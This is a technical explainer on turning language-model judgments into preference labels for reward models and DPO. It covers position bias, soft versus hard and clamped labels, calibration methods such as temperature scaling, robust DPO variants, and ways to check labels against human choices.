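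If the additive model is right, averaging the log-odds is better because it recovers d exactly. But it is very sensitive to extreme probabilities, which are common after a rationale. Suppose A gets 0.99 in first place and 0.02 in second place. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.59. If the 0.99 were 0.9999, it would give 0.93, although the labeler is practically certain at either value. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.51 either way. Log-odds are also infinite when all the sampled verdicts favor one response. Averaging probabilities is the safer default, and averaging log-odds is an option for a labeler that gives moderate probabilities without a rationale.

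The model fits any single pair perfectly, because two readings determine two unknowns. It can be tested only if we assume that b is roughly the same for every pair. *BayesJudge* makes a similar assumption and estimates one position term per labeler from swapped pairs. On SummEval, the term was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favor the second position. If these values are log-odds, the Claude labeler would give the first of two equally good responses a probability of 0.09.

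If b is constant, a developer could estimate it from a few hundred swapped pairs and subtract it from a single reading of each remaining pair, which would save almost half the calls. The reversals between CLEAR and ASAP 2.0 show that a developer cannot reuse one task's correction on another. Even within a task, b may vary with the length or topic of the responses, so the correction needs testing on pairs not used to estimate it.

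### Choosing a winner before or after averaging

A developer who wants a hard label can average the two orders and then take the winner, or take a winner in each order and then combine them. Wang and colleagues compared these procedures using prompts with three answer options, A, B and a tie. When the two orders produced opposite winners, the second procedure returned a tie. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with half credit for a tie:

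| Labeler | Winner in each order first | Average first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with a rationale | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without | 52.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o with a rationale | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o without | 89.3% | 90.3% |

The 16-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B comes entirely from the pairs with conflicting verdicts.

However, for Llama-3.1-8B with a rationale, taking a hard winner from the average increased the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. A tie always has a squared error of 0.25, while a hard winner has an error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Choosing a winner instead of a tie therefore reduces the squared error only if the choice is right more than 75% of the time.

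The changes in accuracy and squared error allow an estimate of how many verdicts conflicted. If every conflict was between opposite winners, the two orders disagreed on about 76% of pairs, and the average of their verdicts picked the right response on about 72% of those. Where the orders agreed, the labeler was right about 78% of the time. By the same calculation, the orders disagreed on only about 6% of pairs for GPT-4o with a rationale, and the average was right on about 55% of those.

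Averaging first is better in both cases, but it makes a large difference only for a labeler with severe position bias. These tests used three-option prompts. With two options, Llama-3.1-8B's readings depended less on the order.

### Ties, discarded pairs and a single random order

A developer can also call conflicting pairs ties, discard them, or show each pair only once in a random order. For responses A and B, the choices lead to these labels:

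| Method | Calls per pair | Label for A | What happens to conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order averaging | 2 | 0.574 | All stay, usually with labels near 0.5 |
| Average, then take the winner | 2 | 1 | All stay, with a hard label |
| Call conflicts ties | 2 | 0.5 | All stay, but the labels lose the direction |
| Discard conflicts | 2 | None | All leave the dataset |
| One random order | 1 | 0.698 or 0.450 | All stay, and position affects each label |

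**Discarding.** *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a strict rule of this type to compare systems, recording a win only when GPT-5.1 picks the same answer in both orders. The rule suits an evaluation, where a false win can mislead. In a training set, it also removes data that the developer has already paid for. If the two orders conflict for 18% of pairs, each remaining pair requires an average of 2.4 calls, and if they conflict for 56%, it requires 4.5.

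Discarding pairs that get conflicting labels in the two orders leaves a set with clearer differences than the original. With Gemma 3 12B on CLEAR, this would remove 43% of the closest quarter of pairs but only 4% of the farthest quarter. A reward model trained on the rest would have fewer examples of the small differences it needs to recognize when comparing two good responses.

Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on the labeler. By estimates from RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B would lose three quarters of its pairs to raise accuracy from 73% to about 78%. GPT-4o would lose only 6% of its pairs, and its averaged verdicts on that 6% were little better than guesses.

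When the two orders produce different winners, recording a tie keeps the pair in the dataset and marks the choice as close. If a labeler returns only one written verdict per order, this is the same as order averaging, because 1 and 0 average to 0.5. Brocai and Becker found that these ties harm an overall ranking less than one might expect from the number of conflicts. They ranked the CLEAR texts from each labeler's verdicts and compared the result with the human ranking. Gemma 3 4B changed its winner on 78% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, but their rankings had similar correlations with the human ranking, 0.68 and 0.69. The pairs with a consistent winner were enough to place most texts roughly correctly.

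When a developer compares labelers, a winner that changes with the order is a more serious warning sign on an obvious pair than on a close one. Across the 12 combinations of labeler and dataset, consistency on the quarter of pairs that were farthest apart correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which was not statistically significant. These results come from educational texts, and ranking 200 texts against each other is easier than learning from pairs that each belong to a different prompt.

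Showing each pair in **one random order** takes half as many model calls as showing it in both, so a developer could label twice as many pairs with the same number of calls. With soft labels, the expected training target is the same as with order averaging, because A is equally likely to get 0.698 or 0.450. The position bias becomes random noise of 0.124 in either direction, and much of it cancels out over thousands of pairs.

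A random order works less well with hard labels, because A's label would be 1 or 0 with equal probability and the training data would not show that the labeler slightly preferred A. Lee and colleagues' experiments do not show how much worse a policy would perform if each pair were labeled in only one order.

The order has to be random. If the newer model's response always came first, position bias would systematically help or harm that model. In RewardBench's original data, the preferred response always comes first, so a labeler that always answered "1" would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues therefore randomized the order for each pair.

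### Rationales can make position bias more severe

Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart the readings from the two orders were, on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported the average gap and the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large differences. With two answer options, the results on RewardBench were:

| Labeler | Average gap: with a rationale | Without | Squared gap: with a rationale | Without |
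|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |

For GPT-4o, a rationale did not change the average gap but more than doubled the average squared gap. With a rationale, the two averages were almost equal, so nearly every gap must have been close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o gave nearly the same reading in both orders on most pairs, but on about 8% of pairs it switched from near certainty about one response to near certainty about the other. Without a rationale, position bias caused smaller shifts on more pairs.

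This may be because a slight lean toward one position influences the opening of the rationale, and the rest of the text then supports the response in that position.

Averaging the two orders works less well when the two rationales argue for opposite responses. Readings of 0.99 and 0.02 average to 0.505, which is nearly a tie, and A's small lead may be meaningless.

The gap also depends on the prompt format. When Llama-3.1-8B scored both responses in the same prompt, without a rationale, the average gap was 0.163, about half the gap for a direct choice. Rating each response in a separate prompt avoids the order effect because each prompt contains only one response.

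### Biases that remain after a swap

Order averaging guarantees only that the label does not depend on which response came first. A labeler that prefers long responses will prefer the longer one in either position. In the additive model, this preference is part of d, so averaging does not remove it. Nor does averaging remove a preference for certain formatting or a familiar writing style.

Discarding conflicting pairs can even make such a bias more prominent. Suppose a labeler always chooses the longer of two summaries when it judges them otherwise equal. It will choose the same summary in both orders, so the pair will not be discarded. Agreement between the two orders is therefore not evidence that a label is correct.

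### Labelers trained for order consistency

Developers can also train a labeler to give the same winner in either order. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, did this as part of a three-stage procedure:

1. They fine-tuned a model on worked judgments, each with a rubric and reasoning.
2. They changed features unrelated to quality, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers. For each comparison, they paired a judgment from a stronger labeler with a biased one from the current model or a weaker one, and used DPO to favor the first.
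3. They used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between single ratings and pairwise choices.

The 8-billion-parameter version matched human annotations on 76.8% of the PandaLM test set, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from. Without the second stage, it reached 75.7%, so that stage added about one percentage point. It is unknown how much of that gain came from the training on order, because the same stage also covered length and formatting.

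Yang and colleagues do not report how often the winner changes after a swap. Their consistency score, which rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, measures how well single ratings agree with pairwise choices. It is therefore unclear whether a developer could safely show FairJudge each pair in only one order. Training rewarded the J1 labelers more directly for choosing the same winner in both orders.

If a labeler passes this test, one call per pair is enough. The test needs only a small sample. If the winner changes on 5% of 300 swapped pairs, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to label the whole dataset in both orders.

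## Choosing soft, hard or clamped labels

Labeling the example pair in both orders gave response A a preference probability of 0.574. A developer can train on 0.574 (a soft label), round it up to 1 (a hard label), or clip it to a fixed range (clamping). The choice determines how far apart the reward model learns to score the two responses.

### The loss for a soft label

Let q be the label and D the score gap, r(A) − r(B). The cross-entropy loss for one pair is:

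loss = −[q log sigmoid(D) + (1 − q) log sigmoid(−D)]

With q = 1 the second term disappears, leaving the usual reward-model loss. The gradient with respect to D is:

gradient = sigmoid(D) − q

Training increases D while the gradient is negative and decreases it while the gradient is positive. It settles where sigmoid(D) equals q, which gives:

D = log(q / (1 − q))

| Label q | Score gap at the optimum |
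|---|---|
| 0.574 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 1 | No finite value |

The soft label for the example pair therefore trains the reward model to score A 0.30 points above B.

The loss on a soft label cannot reach zero. For q = 0.574 its minimum is 0.682, barely below the 0.693 that equal scores produce. A high training loss on close pairs is therefore normal. To track progress, a developer can subtract each label's minimum from its loss.

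### Why a hard label has no finite optimum

With q = 1, the gradient is sigmoid(D) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. The gap stays finite in practice because training stops and the reward model has to fit other pairs too. But its size then depends partly on the learning rate and the length of training, and no longer on how close the choice was for the labeler.

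A hard label also has more influence at the start. When both scores are equal, the gradient is −0.5 for a hard label and −0.074 for the soft label of 0.574, so rounding the label makes the gradient almost seven times as large.

Hard labels from people are less of a problem if each label is one person's choice. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs similar to A and B, and people choose the more complete summary in 574 of them. If the reward model cannot tell these pairs apart, the average target is 0.574 and the best gap is again 0.30. If a language model instead assigns 0.574 to all 1,000 pairs, rounding makes every hard label the same and removes the disagreement from the data. Drawing each hard label at random, with a 0.574 probability of being 1, would preserve the average but add noise that the soft label avoids.

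### Clamping and label smoothing

Clamping to the range 0.4 to 0.6 replaces every label above 0.6 with 0.6 and every label below 0.4 with 0.4. A label of 0.98 becomes 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 instead of 3.89. The label of 0.574 is already in the range, so it does not change.

For near-certain labels, this amounts to label smoothing, an older technique for training classifiers that mixes each hard label y with an even split:

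smoothed label = (1 − ε) × y + ε / 2

With ε = 0.8, a label of 1 becomes 0.6 and a label of 0 becomes 0.4. If almost all the labels are close to 0 or 1, as they usually are when the labeler writes a rationale first, clamping produces almost the same targets. Both methods then train the reward model as if the labeler picked the wrong response 40% of the time.

Smoothing and clamping differ on moderate labels. Smoothing moves 0.574 to 0.515 and 0.80 to 0.56, so the labels keep their order, while clamping turns 0.80 and 0.98 into the same target.

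Smaller gaps also weaken the reward's effect in reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by exp(D/β), where D is the gap between their rewards. For β = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, a gap of 3.89 makes the better one 49 times as likely, while a gap of 0.41 makes it only 1.5 times as likely. Shrinking all the gaps by a factor of 9.6 has the same effect as making the KL penalty 9.6 times as strong, unless the developer rescales the rewards afterwards. A stronger penalty might therefore provide some of the benefit of clamping.

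### What Constitutional AI found

Bai and colleagues tried soft, hard and clamped labels. When the labeler gave no rationale, soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. The team attributes this to the labeler's good calibration.

When the labeler wrote a rationale first, clamping its near-certain probabilities to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The team used the 40–60% range for its main results.

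Bai and colleagues describe these comparisons in a few sentences, as qualitative impressions without a table of results, so the size of each effect is unknown. The policies also date from 2022.

The reason such tight clamping helped is not obvious. In the earlier example with two kinds of rationale, 70% of rationales led to a label of 0.97 and 30% to a label of 0.06. If the developer samples one rationale per pair, the average target over many similar pairs is 0.70, which is correct. Clamping changes the average to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is too cautious. So clamping improves the targets only if the labeler is still overconfident after averaging over its rationales. Otherwise the benefit must come from another effect, such as the smaller rewards.

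The mix of data may also have mattered, because the reward model learned from human helpfulness labels too. Clamping only the harmlessness labels reduces their influence on the reward model's scores, and this alone could make a policy less preachy. A developer with a different mix has no particular reason to copy the 40–60% range.

### Three meanings of a soft label

A label of 0.7 can describe at least three situations, and they call for different targets:

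| What the number describes | Example | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler's uncertainty | One of two math solutions is wrong, and the labeler gives a 70% chance that it is B | 0.7 until someone checks the answer, then 1 or 0 |
| Disagreement among people | Seven readers in ten prefer A because it is complete, and three prefer B because it is short | 0.7, however many more readers vote |
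| The size of the quality gap | A is the same text as B with one spelling mistake corrected | A small score gap, although nearly everyone prefers A |

More information can reduce the labeler's uncertainty. A stronger labeler, a longer rationale or a calculator might settle the math problem, so such a pair is worth more effort before training. When people genuinely disagree about which response is better, that effort would be wasted, and forcing the label to 1 would erase the minority's preference.

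The Bradley–Terry model treats a small gap and a close vote as the same thing, so the spelling example does not fit it. If every reader picks the corrected text, the vote share is 1, which no finite gap can produce, even though the improvement is trivial. To represent the size of an improvement, a developer needs a different measurement, such as the difference between two ratings, and a loss that uses it as a target gap or as a weight.

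The token probabilities of "1" and "2" do not show whether a near-even split comes from a difference in taste or from the labeler's uncertainty. For A and B, 0.574 probably reflects taste, since both summaries are easy to check against the post. For tasks with one right answer, a similar value is more likely to reflect uncertainty.

### Correcting overconfident labels

Soft labels are useful as probabilities only if they are calibrated. Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides the log-odds of every label by the same number T:

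corrected label = sigmoid(log(q / (1 − q)) / T)

A value of T above 1 moves labels toward 0.5. To find T, a developer collects human choices on a few hundred pairs, computes the labeler's order-averaged probability for each pair, and chooses the T that gives the lowest average loss against the human choices. Suppose the labeler gives 0.98 on a group of pairs, but people agree with it on 80% of them. The log-odds are 3.89 for 0.98 and 1.39 for 0.80, so T = 3.89 / 1.39 = 2.8 would lower the labels for this group to 0.80.

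This is how the three methods change the same labels:

| Original label | Clamped to 0.4–0.6 | Smoothed with ε = 0.8 | Temperature of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.515 | 0.527 |
| 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.621 |
| 0.98 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1 |

Temperature scaling keeps more of the difference between a fairly clear pair and a very clear one than clamping does, but it cannot change a label of exactly 1, because its log-odds are infinite. Written verdicts and unanimous votes produce such labels, so they need smoothing first.

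Large corrections can be necessary. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to general-purpose models, all of which were overconfident. This reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A temperature of 9 would turn a preference label of 0.98 into 0.61, close to the value that Bai and colleagues' clamping gives.

A single temperature cannot correct a label that favors the wrong response, because it never moves a label across 0.5. It may also fail on new data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) warns that a fitted temperature is highly specific to the dataset it was fitted on, so a developer who adds a new task or a new source of responses should fit it again.

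The policy can cause such a change during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a labeler to judge whether single answers to math problems were correct. They averaged over both orders of the answer options and then applied Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. They fitted both numbers on 1,024 labeled answers from other models and kept them fixed during reinforcement learning.

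On the policy's own answers, a labeler with a specially trained output layer had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for one that used ordinary token probabilities. Both had the same underlying model and the same correction. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, even the better labeler was overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The specially trained labeler's developers ran this comparison, and it tested correctness, which is easier to define than preference. Still, the result is a good reason to recheck calibration on fresh responses from the policy.

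*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends Platt scaling as a robust default, since temperature scaling cannot correct errors that are larger in one direction than the other. For pairwise labels averaged over both orders, the constant that Platt scaling adds should be zero, because swapping the names A and B must turn a label of q into 1 − q. Platt scaling then reduces to temperature scaling. It is more useful for pointwise questions such as "Is this response correct?", where a labeler may say "yes" too often.

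More flexible corrections need more varied data. In the same comparison, isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, overfitted when the scores had only a few distinct values. Shares calculated from five or ten sampled verdicts also have only a few distinct values.

A similar fit can turn ratings into soft labels. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies the difference between two scores by a number fitted to human votes and applies the sigmoid. In the earlier pointwise example, A's expected score was 0.4 higher than B's. A multiplier of 0.5 gives a label of 0.55, while a multiplier of 5 gives 0.88. Without human votes, there is no way to tell which label is more accurate.

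The fitted temperature also depends on the kind of human label used. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the usual fit assumes one correct answer per item, so it can favor high confidence even where annotators are evenly split. If seven in ten people prefer A in each of many pairs, individual votes average 0.7, but the majority label is always 1. A developer who wants labels to represent vote shares should fit the temperature to individual votes or to the shares. One baseline in *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) fits a single temperature to the distribution of human votes by minimizing squared error.

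### Training a labeler to predict vote shares

Developers can also train the labeler itself to output better probabilities. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, did this with Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two small models from 2024. Each labeler wrote down the probability that response B was better. The team compared two kinds of training with the same total number of annotations:

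- Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and the labeler learned to write the share of votes for B.
- Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, which is based on the Brier score, a labeler maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual estimate. If 70% of voters prefer B, a labeler that states 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.79, while one that states 1 earns 0.70. The J1 labelers' reward for correct verdicts instead encourages certainty. The Brier reward also works with a single vote per pair, since the votes average out over training.

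The table compares the results on 1,000 held-out prompts. Squared error is the gap between the label and the share of ten votes, and agreement is with the majority:

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Calibration error | Agreement | Qwen: squared error | Calibration error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80.7% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 73.8% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0% |
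| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% |

For Gemma, fitting one temperature gave slightly better calibration than either kind of training. Training was more useful for picking the winner; reinforcement learning added 6 points for Gemma and 12 for Qwen. If a labeler already picks good winners but is overconfident, temperature scaling is probably enough.

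Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied all the votes in this experiment, taking on a randomly chosen persona for each one, so the table measures how well the labelers learned to imitate Gemini's simulated population. On PandaLM, a separate set of human annotations, the trained Gemma labeler agreed with 73.2% of the choices and did better than GPT-4.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained labelers on real human votes, including those from MT-Bench. Their loss has two parts. A KL term with weight α brings the labeler's probabilities closer to the vote shares, and a cross-entropy term with weight 1 − α trains it on the majority choice for stability. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, this is equivalent to training on a sharpened label:

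target = α × vote share + (1 − α) × majority label

With α = 0.8, the stabilizing term turns a vote share of 0.7 into a target of 0.76, which makes the labeler slightly overconfident by design.

Vote shares are also imprecise when there are few voters. With three voters, the share can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and its standard error is 0.26 when the true share is 0.7. To account for this, Chen and colleagues move each vote share, within a fixed distance, to the value that the current labeler fits worst, and train on that value. They report better alignment than training on the majority choice alone.

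### Soft labels in DPO

In DPO, D is the gap between the two scaled log-ratios that replace the scores. Using a soft label unchanged in the loss gives conservative DPO (cDPO). Training then stops widening the gap once the policy's implied preference for A reaches the label.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, proposed using the label as a weight instead. Their method, geometric DPO (GDPO), replaces each response's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

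loss = −log sigmoid((2q − 1) × D)

Here A is the response the labeler favors, so q is at least 0.5. A hard label has a weight of 1, which gives ordinary DPO, while an evenly split label has a weight of 0, so the pair provides no training signal. The example pair has a weight of 0.148.

The next table shows how strongly each method pushes the policy toward A, using a hard label for DPO and 0.574 for the others. A negative number is a push toward B:

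| Current gap D | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 0.30 | 0.426 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.269 | −0.157 | 0.069 |

Both soft methods start with the same push toward A. cDPO stops pushing when the gap reaches 0.30 and shrinks any larger gap back to that value, while GDPO keeps pushing gently toward A. GDPO therefore has no finite optimum for a single pair, just like DPO with a hard label.

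To compare the methods, Furuta and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large label pairs in both orders and trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small on the results. They found that labels on popular datasets mostly fell between 0.95 and 1, which leaves little for soft labels to add. They therefore built closer pairs by setting the preferred response from each dataset against a new one from PaLM 2 Large. They also used Plasma Plan, a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, and a version of it without the labels of 0.8 and above. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each policy beat PaLM 2 Large:

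| Dataset | DPO, hard labels | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan without clear pairs | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

GDPO was better than ordinary DPO by 2 or 3 points on all five datasets. Using the soft label as a target did worse than rounding it on four of them, and much worse when most pairs were close.

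However, cDPO was the best of the three at predicting which response the labeler would prefer, averaged over three kinds of test pair. To explain this, Furuta and colleagues argue that matching preference probabilities suits a reward model, but a policy needs to put its highest probability on a good response. If training stops early on close pairs, a common but mediocre response can remain the most probable. This explanation would also reconcile the result with Constitutional AI, which used soft labels to train a reward model before reinforcement learning.

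The evidence for soft labels is less clear with identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that fits the gap to a finite target even with hard labels. A soft target raised IPO's win rate on harmless dialogue from 80.4% to 81.9%, and on Plasma Plan without clear pairs from 47.6% to 52.4%, but lowered it on the other four datasets in the experiment. PaLM 2 Large both labeled the training data and judged the evaluation, so the gains measure success with that labeler, not with people. The models in the experiment are also now three years old.

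### Allowing for errors in the labels

A soft label can itself be wrong. Kim and colleagues developed DPO-PRO, which trains on the least favorable label within a certain distance of the original. The distance is:

shift = √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

The developer sets ρ, which controls the amount of caution. DPO-PRO subtracts the shift from q when the policy currently favors A more than the reference model did, and adds it when the policy favors B more. It then clips the result to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the soft target. This requires almost no extra computation.

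For the example pair and ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO shifts the label by 0.156. The target is 0.418 while the policy leans toward A and 0.730 while it leans toward B, so training pushes the policy back from either side and the gap settles at zero. The gap also settles at zero for other close pairs, those with labels between about 0.35 and 0.65. For clearer pairs it only shrinks, from 1.39 to 0.72 at a label of 0.80 and from 3.89 to 2.68 at 0.98.

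Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with the small model Phi-3-mini. They took preference probabilities from a reward model as the truth and mixed in a chosen proportion of reversed preferences. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o mini preferred the trained policy's response to the chosen response in the dataset:

| Method | No noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
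|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO did worse than DPO at 0% and 30% noise, and better only at 60%. At 60%, the mixture puts every label on the wrong side of 0.5, so that a true probability of 0.9, for example, becomes 0.42. DPO-PRO's advantage there comes from learning less from misleading labels, and a developer who suspected this problem would do better to fix the labels.

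The test on the maternal health program is more realistic, because each soft label was the share of ten GPT-4o mini verdicts that favored one option on a difficult task. Without added noise, the policies trained with DPO-PRO scored between 1% and 6% higher than the DPO policy on reward functions designed by people, but their win rates were mixed. Extra caution may be worthwhile when the labeler is unreliable, but it worsens results when the labels are good.

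Other methods estimate each label's reliability from the training data. *RE-PO* (2025) uses expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating how reliable the labels are and updating the model. It replaces hard labels with the resulting confidences.

### Whether to filter out close pairs

Many developers remove close pairs before DPO. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) kept only the 307 of 382 pairs on which the labeler chose the same winner in two passes, and used those choices as hard labels. After training on 89 of these pairs, a policy with 0.6 billion parameters won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. This shows that a small filtered set can be effective, but the paper did not compare this policy with one trained on all the pairs.

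In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how close pairs affect DPO. They measured closeness as the difference between the two responses' ratings in UltraFeedback, divided the pairs into three levels of closeness, and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell steadily as the differences became smaller. One possible cause is that training with DPO on two similar responses can reduce the probability of both, including the preferred one.

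The team's alternative, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the clear pairs, from the largest difference to the smallest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response from each of the 7,387 closest pairs. The table compares it with ordinary DPO and SelectiveDPO, which filters out difficult pairs according to their DPO loss. GPT-4.1 judged all the responses:

| Method, with Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
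|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but worst on Arena-Hard. A more direct test kept the DPO stage the same and varied only what happened to the close pairs afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning on them gave a clearly higher length-adjusted win rate than discarding them.

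The results depend heavily on which pairs count as close. When Pang and colleagues raised the maximum rating difference for a close pair from 0.5 to 1, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, about half the dataset counted as close, and the win rate was 3.8%, far below that of ordinary DPO. Imitating the preferred response also makes sense only if that response is good, and both responses in a close pair can be poor.

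These experiments used hard labels, which give a close pair the same target as a clear one. Filtering is less necessary when a reward model is trained on calibrated soft labels, because a label near 0.5 already leads to only a small gap between the two responses' rewards.

When the close pairs matter, a developer can also pay for human labels on those pairs alone. *VA-Judger* (2026), a project on generated video with sound, did this for all 9,146 of its close pairs after a pilot study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 close pairs. If the project had kept Gemini's verdicts, a calibrated label for the clip Gemini chose would have averaged about 0.6.

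## Checking the labels before training on them

The procedure now turns the pair A and B into a label of 0.574, and a developer could run it on tens of thousands of other pairs. A test on a few hundred pairs shows whether the labels are good enough to train on:

1. Draw a random sample of the pairs that the labeler will judge, and have people choose the better response in each.
2. Label the sample with the final procedure, including both orders, and compute labeler agreement.
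3. Compute the Brier score, which also takes each label's confidence into account.
4. Compute agreement separately for each kind of prompt, and for pairs with small and large differences in length.

The sample should exclude pairs that the developer used to choose the prompt or fit a temperature. Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts on summarization, and the best one will usually score a little higher on the pairs used to select it than on new ones. The sample also has to resemble the rest of the dataset, because a labeler's error rate can change with response length, style or prompt type, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns.

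An agreement rate of 75% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points when measured on 500 pairs and 6.1 points on 50, so each category needs a few hundred pairs of its own.

A panel of language models is a poor substitute for human choices. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 matched the majority vote of three frontier models on 97.1% of grading decisions, but its own vote counted toward that majority. Labelers can also make the same mistakes. On the advertising pairs in *LLMAdBench*, five of the eight labelers agreed more with one another than with the other three. The vote of all eight was less accurate than Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on human preferences.

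### Agreement and the Brier score

Labeler agreement ignores how confident each label was. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the labels and the human choices:

Brier score = average of (q − y)²

Here q is the preference probability for response A, and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. Lower scores are better. A sample of five pairs, starting with the example pair, might look like this:

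| Label q | Human choice | Same winner? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.574 | A | Yes | 0.181 |
| 0.90 | A | Yes | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | A | Yes | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | B | Yes | 0.090 |
| 0.75 | B | No | 0.563 |

Agreement is 80% and the Brier score is 0.177. Setting every label to 0.5 would score 0.25. Rounding the labels to 0 or 1 would score 0.20, because the Brier score of hard labels is one minus the agreement. The soft labels do better here because most were closer to the human choice than to the alternative, and the one wrong label was not exactly 0 or 1.

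The score also depends on how much people disagree. If a share p of people prefer A, the expected squared error is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

When 70% of people prefer A, even a perfect label of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between labelers tested on the same pairs. On RewardBench, where each pair has one right answer, Wang and colleagues measured scores of 0.102 for GPT-4o and 0.155 for Llama-3.1-8B when they compared mean ratings without a rationale.

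A poor Brier score can come from choosing the wrong winners or from assigning them the wrong probabilities. Grouping the pairs by the probability the labeler gave its favorite, then measuring how often human raters agree in each group, helps distinguish the two causes. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) applied this check to GPT-6 Luna, which was used to predict which of two answers a described student would prefer. The labeler gave its favorite a probability of 0.8 or more in 63% of the comparisons, and the human raters chose the same answer in 81% of those. If the check shows overconfidence, temperature scaling may correct it.

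When a labeler returns scores as well as a verdict, the two can also be checked for agreement. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* found that the labeler chose the response it scored lower in 11.6% of comparisons with a winner.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Lee and colleagues compare their best labeler's 78.0% agreement on summarization with the 73–77% of pairs on which Stiennon and colleagues (2020) estimated that human annotators agreed with one another. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison does not show that the labeler is better than a person.

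The 78.0% comes from pairs on which the human annotator gave one of the most confident ratings. People would probably agree on those pairs more often than on the full dataset.

A labeler can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without judging better than they do. Suppose that in every pair, 85% of people prefer one response. Two people chosen at random then pick the same winner 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745), while a labeler that always picks the popular response matches a random person 85% of the time.

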